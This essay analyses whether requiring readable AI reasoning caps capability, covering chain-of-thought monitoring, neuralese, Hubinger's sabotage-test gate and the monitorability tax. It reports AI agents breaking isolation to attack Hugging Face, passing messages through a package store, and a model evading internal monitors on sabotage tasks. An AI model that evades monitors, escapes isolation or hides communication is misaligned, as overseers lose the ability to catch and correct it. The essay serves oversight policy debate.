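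Slosser and Olsen aren't persuaded, because an official's motives are hidden too and people tend to make up respectable reasons afterwards. They judge reasons by whether they justify the decision in law, and think an AI system might supply such reasons as well as a person could. They also think the reasons that count are the institution's, not those of the official who signed the letter.

This seems right for a refused benefit claim, because a judge can compare the stated reasons with the statute without knowing who or what wrote them. It works much less well when the question is whether an agent is trying to do harm, because an agent that wanted to hide sabotage would also offer a good justification. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed to know what the agents were trying to do, and a well-argued defence of the break-in would not have shown that.

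People are also subject to pressures that mostly don't apply to AI systems. A surgeon can lose a licence, face a lawsuit or go to prison. A surgeon's bad habit harms that surgeon's patients, while a flaw in a widely used model can appear in every hospital that runs it. People can plot silently, but 700 of them could hardly organise a break-in without talking or writing to one another, which gives investigators evidence to find. A legibility requirement would preserve similar evidence for AI systems. Courts don't require scans of witnesses' brains, and the requirement needn't demand a full account of a model's internal arithmetic.

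Opponents can answer that the hospital or the developer can still be sued, which is true and may be enough for many tools. But the people accountable for the machine need to know something about its reasons. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis or a treatment, and that doctors who rely on a black box without understanding its reasons would erode that duty. In a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. By that distinction, a program that helps a radiologist read a scan may be acceptable, while Hinton's surgeon, operating alone, probably isn't.

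### Rivals and defenders

A compulsory rule would keep careful developers from falling behind their domestic rivals. But one country's law doesn't bind another country's developers, so opponents argue that a country with the rule could fall behind countries without it.

OpenAI's decisions illustrate the pressure to compete. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company turned to very large-scale training because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. He gives the same reason for its current work towards AI that improves itself, but adds that he isn't saying the research community should collectively choose to greatly accelerate this research. A government might well feel it has to compete too, even if it doubts that the race is wise.

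How much a country would lose depends on its lead and on the delay. In the earlier illustration, a rule that doubled costs while costs were falling threefold each year delayed developers by 7.6 months. A country whose developers were a year ahead would keep a little over four months of that lead, and one whose developers were six months ahead would fall behind. If the rule imposed a true ceiling, any lead would eventually disappear.

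Falling behind matters most if the leading systems are needed for protection. Pachocki calls this need the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming better than any person at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. He expects worse threats to follow. An agent trained to do harm may go further than its trainer intended. Some agents will pursue their own objectives and try to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. AI may also help someone engineer a pathogen. Defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

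Suppose defenders now get each new level of capability nine months before attackers do, and use the time to find and repair weaknesses. A delay of 7.6 months that affected only defenders would leave them about six weeks. But if attackers mostly steal or misuse models from developers who obey the rule, the rule delays them too, and defenders keep their nine-month lead. The argument therefore depends heavily on where attackers get their models, and a rule in one country harms defence most when attackers can get equally strong models elsewhere.

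Pachocki himself limits the argument, saying that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that racing forward at all costs seems absurd given the stakes. He wants today's voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress in any case.

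His essay also suggests a reply. Pachocki says that defenders need AI that is aligned as well as powerful. He thinks it is arguably even more important at present to be able to check whether alignment methods have worked than to have the methods themselves, and OpenAI's main bet for checking them has been to monitor the chain of thought. A system that guards a power grid needs deep access to the grid. If its operators give up readable reasoning to make it stronger, they lose much of their evidence that it is aligned.

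A rule could exempt some work by strong opaque models, such as looking for software flaws on an isolated machine, if engineers confirmed each flaw before acting on it. The engineers would then be relying on results they could check. Live defence leaves less time for checking, so an exemption would be harder to justify there. Even on an isolated machine, safety depends on the isolation holding, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face.

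### A standard that may not last

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised a different objection in September 2026, during the argument over Astra's design. He thought readable chains of thought would always be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He admired the work of protecting them and considered it worthwhile, but he opposed making it a principle that the chain of thought must stay legible to humans. He called strategies based on that principle "definitely doomed" and said efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond the chain of thought.

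If Achiam is right, a law that requires readable chains of thought could fail in two ways. Regulators might enforce it strictly after capable systems had stopped reasoning in readable text. The law would then cap capability, whether or not lawmakers had intended that, though supporters of a cap could accept this outcome. Or regulators might keep accepting text that looked readable but no longer contained the reasoning that mattered. Nobody should want that outcome, because it would give the public a false assurance without limiting capability.

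Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation disagreed with Achiam, replying that if something is useful now and nobody has a long-term replacement, the fact that it will eventually break is not a good reason to break it now. Achiam answered that he could imagine few worse strategies than coordinating everyone around a technique this brittle, which he considered an unsound basis for safety from the start. Shavit pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, on how to measure whether chain-of-thought monitoring works and how far people can rely on it.

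Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was "total bullshit" to make the broader claim that readable reasoning doesn't matter, whether because interpretability will take over or because such reasoning is already useless. He said the chain of thought was the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and that losing it would be a major tragedy. Nanda works on interpretability, so he has no obvious reason to play down what it can do. He wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he thought a gradual slide towards a large number of loops would be very bad.

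Shavit and Nanda have the stronger argument about whether to abandon the tool, because a weakening safeguard is worth keeping until there is a replacement. Shavit's point about measurement also answers part of the worry about false assurance, provided that the tests show the decline before anyone relies on a monitor that no longer works.

Achiam's objection has more force against a statute, because a developer can stop relying on a technique in a week, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and years more to amend it. If a law takes two years to pass and readable reasoning lasts for three, the law is useful for one year. By the end of that year, auditors, courts and perhaps other governments will have built their procedures around it. An outcome rule that accepted other evidence of what a system is doing would be less exposed to this problem.

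The law might also keep reasoning readable for longer than Achiam expects, if the design choices it prohibits turn out to explain much of the decline in readability.

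## The view that the limit is a gate that research can open

On a middle view, a legibility requirement could stop a capable system, but only until its developers could show that people can oversee it. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and few people would call that a cap on aviation. Whether the comparison works for AI depends mostly on whether oversight can improve as fast as the systems do.

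### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described such a gate in 2026, in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. He thinks the risk reports in which AI companies explain why they consider their models safe rely most on the claim that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That claim depends on the chain of thought, since models still struggle to do anything so difficult without discussing it in writing. Hubinger objects to neuralese almost entirely because it could make sabotage easier to hide, so he would test for hidden sabotage directly.

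Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it can't complete serious sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could use any interpretability technique that the company uses in practice. Testers would first try hard to bring out the model's abilities, then check whether it could deceive the monitor, regardless of whether it would choose to. A developer therefore couldn't pass by arguing that its model is well behaved. Hubinger would probably begin with a milder step than a full ban, such as a joint statement by the companies or a transparency measure.

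He expects that people who disagree about neuralese can agree on this. Some of its defenders say interpretability will let overseers audit opaque reasoning. If they are right, the tests should show it, and the gate won't block them.

Hubinger concedes that this is "in some sense" a capability-based gate, since a model too weak to sabotage anything would pass easily and a stronger one might not. But he says developers should always be able to unblock themselves. If the model has become too capable for the monitor, they can improve the monitor or the interpretability tools behind it. If a new design or training method caused the failure, they can reverse it. The gate would still apply if reasoning stopped being readable, which was Achiam's worry about laws built around the chain of thought, but developers would then have to pass it by other means.

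Because the monitor uses the company's own tools, two companies could have the same model and only the one with better tools could lawfully use it. A company's permitted level of capability would therefore depend on research results that money can't guarantee.

One commenter supported the proposal but still called it "somewhat of a capability cap". Models can already do a good deal of reasoning without putting it into words, and the commenter expected scaling to keep improving that ability even if developers were careful with the chain of thought. The gate would therefore cap scaling, "or at least require that interp/monitoring keep up", and scaling is the main way to make models more capable. The commenter saw this as a merit because terms like "neuralese" seemed too vague for binding rules, while a test would restrict the kind of scaling that makes models harder to monitor.

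Hubinger and this commenter seem to agree on what the gate would do. The choice between "gate" and "cap" depends on whether monitoring keeps up, which the commenter addresses in the last clause.

### When the gate would close

Suppose that, without writing down its reasoning, a system can do tasks that would take a skilled person 8 minutes. Suppose also that this figure doubles every 6 months and that the rule allows at most 60 minutes. These numbers are illustrative.

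Hubinger doesn't define the gate in minutes, but there is a reason to think of it that way. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a two-part safety argument. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that monitoring would catch dangerous reasoning within it. The model may do some reasoning silently, as long as that isn't enough to be dangerous. The 60 minutes represent the point at which the first part of the argument would fail.

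After *t* months the system can do 8 × 2^(t/6) minutes of unwritten work. It reaches the limit when

8 × 2^(t/6) = 60, so t = 6 × log₂(7.5) ≈ 17 months.

Now suppose that better tools let overseers cope with more unwritten reasoning, so that the allowance doubles every 12 months. The rule binds when

8 × 2^(t/6) = 60 × 2^(t/12), so t = 12 × log₂(7.5) ≈ 35 months.

By then the allowance and what the system can do have both reached 450 minutes, or seven and a half hours. If the tools double the allowance every 6 months, it stays 7.5 times as large as what the system can do, and the rule never limits the system.

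More generally, if unwritten reasoning doubles every *h* months and the allowance doubles every *a* months, with *a* longer than *h*, the rule binds after log₂(7.5) ÷ (1/h − 1/a) months. Developers can therefore postpone that date by improving the tools or by choosing designs and training methods that add less unwritten reasoning.

| Unwritten reasoning doubles every | Allowance doubles every | Rule binds after |
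|---|---|---|
| 6 months | never | 17 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 35 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | never |
| 9 months | never | 26 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | 105 months |

If tools do not improve, slowing the growth of unwritten reasoning from doubling every 6 months to doubling every 9 gains only 9 months. If the allowance doubles every 12 months, the same change gains almost six years. The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates when they are close, so predicting whether such a rule would bind requires good estimates of both. Single jumps also matter, since a new design that raised the starting figure from 8 minutes to 16 would cut the 35 months to 23.

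Smooth doubling is probably the least realistic assumption, particularly for the tools. If the tools instead did not improve for three years and then raised the limit tenfold, to 600 minutes, developers following the rule would reach the old limit in month 17 and stay there until month 36, a soft pause of about 19 months. By then, developers without the rule would have reached 512 minutes. If the developers following the rule could catch up at once, they would reach the new limit about six weeks later.

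### Whether oversight can keep up

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects general AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He gives several reasons why OpenAI can rely less on the chain of thought than it used to. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary they try to keep around the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has made models much smarter even without written reasoning.

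Research could probably remove some of these causes more easily than others. A developer might find a way to separate reasoning from messages again. The effect of pretraining looks harder to reverse, because it comes from the improvement that developers are paying for. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that as base models get better at predicting text, the finished models can do more without a chain of thought. Ordinary progress therefore uses up the allowance in the example even if nobody builds neuralese.

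Pachocki sees some hope of solving the problem. He thinks a better understanding of how different training objectives interact could make chains of thought easier to monitor. He also sees great value in training monitors that have direct access to a model's internal numbers.

Some early evidence suggests that developers can restore monitorability after it has declined. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its own output. The method uses no monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models where monitorability had declined, for reasons that included compression of the reasoning and training against a monitor. In models without such a decline, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

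This supports Hubinger's claim that a developer whose model fails has options. But it bears more on what a model writes than on what it can do without writing. A developer could make every written step more informative and still have a system that can do 450 minutes of work without writing out its reasoning. To oversee that work, developers need tools that read the model's internal numbers or catch harmful actions directly.

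Pachocki also observes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been intertwined with general AI progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when developers built reasoning models. He now wants to direct increasingly automated research at finding new methods of this kind. If that research needs the strongest models, a gate that stops the company from using them internally also slows the research needed to open it. The company could still use the strongest model that had passed, which may be good enough for much interpretability research, but nobody knows whether it would be good enough for the most important research.

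### Who decides that the gate is open

Another commenter gave the fullest criticism of Hubinger's proposal in the discussion. They tentatively preferred it to no commitment but thought an architecture rule would do some things better. Their main argument was about incentives. Under an outcome rule, the dispute begins after people have put great effort into a model and have several strong reasons to ship it. The evidence will be open to interpretation, because people can disagree about how hard testers should push the model and how much test results show about daily use inside the company. The commenter expected these judgements to be biased every time in favour of deployment.

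The same applies to Hubinger's two ways of getting unblocked. If a developer announced better monitoring, somebody would have to decide whether it was good enough. Reversing a design choice could mean repeating an enormously expensive training run. The commenter expected developers to settle for halfway measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, and then argue about whether those had worked. Bakker and Anwar's method could be a real remedy or a halfway measure, depending on how well it works on frontier models.

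The commenter also pointed out that sabotage tests cover only kinds of misbehaviour testers already know to look for. A chain of thought can reveal things nobody thought to test for. If companies relied on the tests alone, they would overestimate how well they could oversee their models.

Someone in the thread took the opposite view of the politics, arguing that it is easier to get a new technique removed from the next training run with clear evidence that it harms monitoring than on suspicion. The critic agreed that evidence helps but doubted that it would arrive in time, because a new architecture might change how fast unwritten reasoning improves without changing its level much at first.

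If the new design in the earlier example shortens the doubling time from 6 months to 5, the system can do about 18 minutes of unwritten work after six months instead of 16, a difference that testers could easily mistake for noise. After two years it can do about 223 minutes instead of 128. By then the company may have built several generations of models on the design, and other companies may have copied it.

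The argument over Astra followed a roughly similar course on a smaller scale. It took place days before the model's release, when the model was already finished. After news of its recurrent depth broke, OpenAI offered one number in its defence, saying that the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim reports that this did not fully reassure critics, some of whom thought no company should take any step that might weaken monitorability.

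OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a real internal gate. The company introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. It paused work that didn't comply with its new safeguards until the work complied. So a developer can use such a gate and still release a frontier model. However, in adversarial tests, where testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI released it with extra monitoring, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Hubinger's rule, by contrast, ignores what a model would choose to do, so those results might have kept Astra out of use altogether if the tasks counted as serious sabotage. The critic expected people to disagree about that kind of question.

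Redwood Research wants companies to publish a policy stating in advance what evidence would show that a suspect architecture doesn't reduce monitorability, so that some of the argument can happen earlier. Outside experts would review the tests regularly, perhaps every six months. The reviews would cover research prototypes as well as products if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months before. Stopping a design at that stage costs a company much less than abandoning a finished model. Redwood also suggests comparing how much a new method improves unwritten reasoning with how much it improves overall capability, and checking the result against the historical trend. This could show that unwritten reasoning was starting to improve unusually fast before its level was clearly out of line with overall capability.

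Hubinger's critic came to favour both a ban on the most opaque designs and tests of monitorability. The ban would reduce some of the reliance on the tests and give interpretability researchers more time. The critic was also interested in a version with no pass mark, in which companies would publish the monitorability of the models they use internally and have a third party vouch for the results. This would remove most of the reason to game the tests, but it would also mean that no model could be blocked for a poor result. Another commenter thought that designs with unlimited hidden computation would be easier to ban than the gradual drift of ordinary models towards unreadable text, because such designs can be defined precisely.

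Another commenter asked how anyone could still rely on monitoring after the failures of 2026. The Hugging Face agents wrote readable reasoning, but that didn't stop the attack. Part of the answer is that Hubinger's wording limits the monitor to what the company uses in practice. A test with a better monitor than the one the company runs every day would have missed the problem. Even with a gate, somebody would still need to check that the company kept using the monitor.

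### One company's limit or everyone's

The Stack also reports that OpenAI has an unspecified limit on how much monitorability its models may lose. This limit is a gate, since new evidence of alignment would lift it. But because the limit is unspecified, outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it or whether the next model has crossed it, and OpenAI could move it without anyone noticing.

Pachocki doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough and wants shared safety standards made mandatory. He says OpenAI will hold off on further scaling on its own when necessary. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the standards are in place. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for AI that improves itself, welcomed the idea of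 voluntary slowdowns but doubted that every developer would make them when needed. He called for shared safety standards, with enough transparency for others to see whether companies meet them. Otherwise, he said, the industry would just be waiting for more incidents.

Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI stopped where it was. Kokotajlo said this would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a much looser norm, under which a developer might, for example, forgo a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. The Forum adds that other considerations may override this advice, and its example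 doesn't cover large gains in capability.

How much coordination the limit requires depends on the monitorability tax, meaning how much developers give up by obeying the limit. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treat this as the central question. Voluntary agreements, national policy and international agreements could all help keep careful developers from losing to less careful rivals. Which of them is necessary depends on the size of the tax, which the report weighs against the benefit to society of keeping systems monitorable.

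The earlier formula converts a tax into a delay. If computing costs fall threefold a year, a developer that pays 5% more falls about 16 days behind. Many companies would accept that to protect their reputation or to debug their own models, so a voluntary agreement might hold. A 50% tax means a delay of about four and a half months. A company could lose important customers in that time, so it would want the law to bind its domestic rivals too. A tenfold tax means a delay of about 25 months. A government would then have reason to fear that its whole industry would fall behind foreign competitors, so it would probably want an international agreement first. These thresholds are guesses, and a country with a large lead could accept a larger tax. A tax greater than the benefit to society would not be worth paying.

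Current evidence doesn't show which of these cases applies. Kahn reports that in some studies looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If savings of that size held for frontier models, a developer that refused them would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance, and would be delayed by between eight months and a little over two years. But savings found in research models often shrink at scale, and OpenAI describes its use of the technique as limited.

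One co-author of the Institute's report has become less sure of the case for coordination. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, this author guesses that readable reasoning is still worth trying to preserve, but sees a real risk that the effort backfires. The effort now seems less clearly worthwhile to the author than it did at the start of the project. The author particularly wants researchers to estimate how large the efficiency gains from neuralese will be. Other priorities are to make readable reasoning more efficient and to learn to interpret a model's internal states in case developers adopt neuralese anyway.

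The report's recommendations are meant to make sense whatever the tax turns out to be. It recommends that developers improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, and that governments build the means to verify compliance before they need them. It also recommends that outside researchers work on monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case the attempt to preserve existing ones fails. If the limit is a gate, this research would also raise the allowance.

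### When a gate behaves as a ceiling

A gate is a ceiling in the strict sense only if the allowance stops rising for good and developers can't make systems more capable without using more of it. If the allowance stays at 60 minutes, a company might still build better systems by having them write longer and better chains of thought. It has less room to do so if every improvement also adds unwritten reasoning, as draganover's evidence suggests for base models.

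If the allowance keeps rising but too slowly, the gate imposes a growing delay. In the 12-month case, lawful developers continue after month 35 at the pace of the tools. They reach in month 59 the level that unrestricted developers reach in month 47, and in month 85 the level that unrestricted developers reach in month 60. They still reach every level, so Hubinger could fairly say that the gate keeps opening. But a company that falls another month behind for every month of progress elsewhere may not see much difference between this gate and a cap.

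The delay would be worse if the rule also slowed the research, as Pachocki's point about intertwined progress implies it might. Suppose that once the rule binds, researchers without access to the strongest models need 24 months to double the allowance instead of 12. The allowance would then reach twice its month-35 level in month 59 instead of month 47. An exemption for supervised safety research on isolated machines would reduce this effect, but it would let some people use models that had failed the test.

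A developer facing a closed gate also can't know how long it will stay closed. A company can plan for a tax or for a moratorium with an end date, but it can't schedule a discovery in interpretability. It can't tell a gate that will open in two years from one that never will, and investors may treat the two alike. Supporters of a pause wouldn't mind this uncertainty, but it weakens the assurance that developers can always unblock themselves. Hubinger's second remedy, going back to an earlier design, is more dependable, though it works only when the design was the problem.

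How far the allowance can rise also depends on what the rule requires. Any evidence that a monitor would catch sabotage can open Hubinger's gate, and the monitor is itself an AI system that improves along with the others. A strict legibility requirement is met only if people can follow the reasoning. Tools can help by translating and summarising it, but people's time and ability to follow a difficult argument don't double every 12 months or over any longer period. Under a strict rule, the allowance would stop rising at some point unless lawmakers accepted a substitute for human understanding, as mathematicians can when a computer checks a proof that nobody fully understands.

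## Whether reasoning that people can follow must run out

The limits of human understanding make a legibility requirement a cap on AI capability only if some achievable work can never be done with reasoning that people can follow. There are four arguments that such work exists. They concern plans too clever to check, explanations too long to read, computations nobody can shorten, and the extra power of opaque reasoning. Chess and the mathematics of 2026 provide cases for testing them.

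### Plans too clever to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A more capable system is useful because it finds options that people would miss.
2. People therefore can't check every option it considers, or foresee everything that would follow from its choice.
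3. The choice takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand.
4. So if people can fully predict the effects of a system's plans in some domain, the system is much weaker than they are in that domain.

Yudkowsky compares the checkers to people in the thirteenth century looking at a correct design for an air conditioner. They couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they didn't know.

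For many problems, checking a plan is far easier than finding it, but the last step relies on the two being about equally hard. Even the largest computers can fail to find the prime factors of a number with several hundred digits, but anyone with a laptop can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

Claims about every possibility are harder to check. Suppose a chess program reports that White can force checkmate, and Black has 20 legal replies at each turn. Confirming a mate in three line by line means checking 20 × 20 = 400 lines. A mate in ten has 20⁹ lines, or 512 billion. The claim that a plan won't lead to disaster also covers every possibility, but the possibilities are events, and nobody has a complete list of them.

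A second AI system can sometimes help people check such claims. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having it attack the first system's claim. In the chess example, the critic would choose the Black replies it thought most damaging, and the judge would follow a single line of ten White moves. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle a class of questions that theorists believe is much wider than the class it could settle by reading one written proof. If the claim survives, though, the judge learns only that this critic found no flaw. A weak critic might miss one, and Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate against the people who made them opponents.

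Yudkowsky's conclusion is also about whether people can foresee all the effects of the reasoning, whereas a legibility requirement only requires that they can follow it well enough to judge it. People often can't foresee all the effects of even their own plans. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930 understood how the machines cooled food, but the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't warn that the gases could damage the ozone layer until 1974.

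The argument has more force against a system that is trying to mislead its checkers. Such a system could look for a plan with convincing stated reasons and a harm that readers will overlook. People might then follow every sentence and still approve a disastrous plan. This is a good reason to doubt that legible reasoning is enough for safety, but it doesn't show that legible reasoning stops being possible at some level of capability.

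### Explanations too long to read

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced systems won't be able to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the explanations that are accurate. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines the first problem as the impossibility of an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". It also suggests ranking algorithms by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand them.

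A simple count shows that some version of this must be true. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 1.2 billion words in 40 years. At a generous 20 bits a word, that is 24 billion bits. A system that takes 40 yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant and answers yes or no has 2⁴⁰ possible applicants, about 1.1 trillion, and could give either answer to each. Singling out one such system therefore takes 1.1 trillion bits. For almost all of these systems, an exact description would take about 46 working lifetimes to read.

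But almost all of these systems give answers that follow no pattern, and no lender would want one. A short rule such as "refuse anyone who has missed two payments" covers all 1.1 trillion possible applicants. The count is also relevant only if an explanation has to reproduce the system's answer in every case, and an applicant who asks why they were refused needs an explanation of only that decision.

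The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, lies between these extremes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of code for a proof checker. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it.

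Much of that length may be unnecessary, since the length of the first proof found is a poor guide to the length of the shortest. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge deliberately let the proof grow and expects most of it to turn out superfluous. The mathematician Thomas Hales describes a similar case in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Another AI-written proof, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, first ran to about 500,000 lines, and pruning later reduced it to about 200,000.

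Writers can also explain a long argument in layers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline of the Riemann proof for mathematicians. It describes how the proof bounds one enormous quantity from above and below, so that the quantity cancels out and nobody has to calculate it. A reader can understand that strategy without working through the steps, and check the details wherever something looks suspicious.

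A group can also divide the reading. A hundred people could read the Riemann code in about three months. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and took decades. No individual mathematician can fully absorb it. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he expects that AI results may likewise need a "village" of mathematicians to interpret them.

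When an explanation is layered and people share the reading, though, most of them end up trusting a summary. Alpöge warns that his account of Claude's parts of the proof "might make zero sense". Suppose 100 people each summarise one part of a long explanation, and an auditor opens 20 parts at random to compare them with the originals. If five summaries are wrong, the auditor has a 68% chance of opening at least one. If someone has falsified a single summary, the chance of opening it is only 20%. Spot checks therefore catch carelessness fairly well but usually miss a single deliberate lie, which is mostly what supporters of a legibility requirement worry about. The problem is worse when the summariser is an AI model, as it was for most of the Hugging Face transcripts.

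Yampolskiy's argument therefore establishes a limit on exact explanations that a single person can absorb, so a rule requiring them would cap AI capability. A rule could instead accept layered explanations, which have no obvious limit on length, but its value would depend on who wrote the layers.

### Computations nobody can shorten

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its outcome than to carry it out. His standard example, Rule 30, builds a pattern of black and white cells row by row. A new cell is black if, of the three cells above it, the left one is black and the other two are white, or the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. Starting from one black cell, the middle column looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut to finding the color of the cell in row *n*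 of that column.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a system that makes full use of its computing power will often be irreducible, meaning that no explanation shorter than the computation could tell people what the system will do. If people insist on being able to predict its behaviour, they have to settle for a system that computes less.

But irreducibility rules out shortcuts for only some questions. In Rule 30, the cell at each end of a new row is always black. The three cells above the new left-hand cell are white, white and black, and the three above the new right-hand cell are black, white and white. The rule produces a black cell in both cases. So we can tell that after a million steps the row is 2,000,001 cells wide and black at both ends, without computing any of the million rows.

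Whether overseers can do the same for a computer program depends on the program and the question. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a method that answers such questions for every program. Developers don't need such a method, because they can choose to run only programs for which they have a proof.

Machine-checked proof makes this practical. Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Each step must apply a permitted rule to something already established. For instance, if the proof contains *A* and "*A* implies *B*", it may add *B*. Checking this step doesn't require understanding what *A* and *B* mean or why anyone would combine them. Lean, the system most mathematicians use, checks proofs with a small central program, and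 other groups have written independent versions in case one contains a bug.

People still have to check two things, which the mathematician Terence Tao lists in his announcement of a registry for such proofs, *Palomar* (2026). They have to make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own, since a convenient false one would let it prove anything, and that the formal statement means what its author says it means. The second kind of mistake is common. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem their papers announced. The Riemann proof is better protected from this mistake because Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis.

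Engineers have used the same method on software. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending this approach to advanced AI. A powerful model would write a program and prove that it meets stated safety conditions. A simple checker that people trust would verify the proof, and the hardware would run only programs with verified proofs. People wouldn't need to understand the model or the proof, because a sound checker rejects any invalid step, however intelligent the system that wrote it.

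Strictly speaking, such a certificate would not satisfy a legibility requirement, because it would prove that a program has a certain property without showing people how the model arrived at the program. A legislature that accepted certificates would be replacing legibility with proof. For properties that engineers can state exactly, proof is stronger, since a valid proof, unlike a chain of thought, has no gaps.

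The property to be proved is hard to state. Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has an exact definition of a plan that does no serious harm. The Hugging Face incident shows how much can depend on the wording. Suppose OpenAI had a proof that its agents could contact only approved services. If the shared store of software packages was one of those services, the proof would have been valid, but the agents could still have used the store to leave one another messages. Investigators also couldn't have learned from a certificate why the agents joined the attack.

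### What opaque reasoning can do that writing can't

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, collects reasons for and against expecting AI companies to switch to opaque reasoning, or neuralese. One reason to expect the switch is that neuralese is "strictly more powerful" than a chain of thought in the limit of capability. A model that can compute privately for any length of time can also write things down whenever that works better, so the extra option can't make it worse.

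This is true, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how the problems a Transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. Without written steps, a model of fixed size can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed set of states. If the number may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows that way.

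An opaque model running for a comparable time can't go beyond this last class either. Given enough steps, the two kinds of model can solve the same problems, though the one that reasons in writing may need far more computation. The theorem shows only that a suitable Transformer exists. It doesn't show that training would find it, or that training would keep the text readable, which is what Achiam doubts.

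The internal state of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' test model consists of 2,048 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, the model could write out the whole state, 32,768 bits, in about 1,930 tokens. By this rough calculation, doing so after every opaque step would multiply the number of passes by nearly 2,000. If costs fall threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, that is a delay of almost seven years, which is very long but not a ceiling on capability.

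The real penalty is probably much smaller, since a model seldom needs every digit of its internal state. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment with GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, in which the opaque version performed about as well with between a third and a tenth as many reasoning steps. On the same assumption about costs, a penalty of that size would mean a delay of one to two years.

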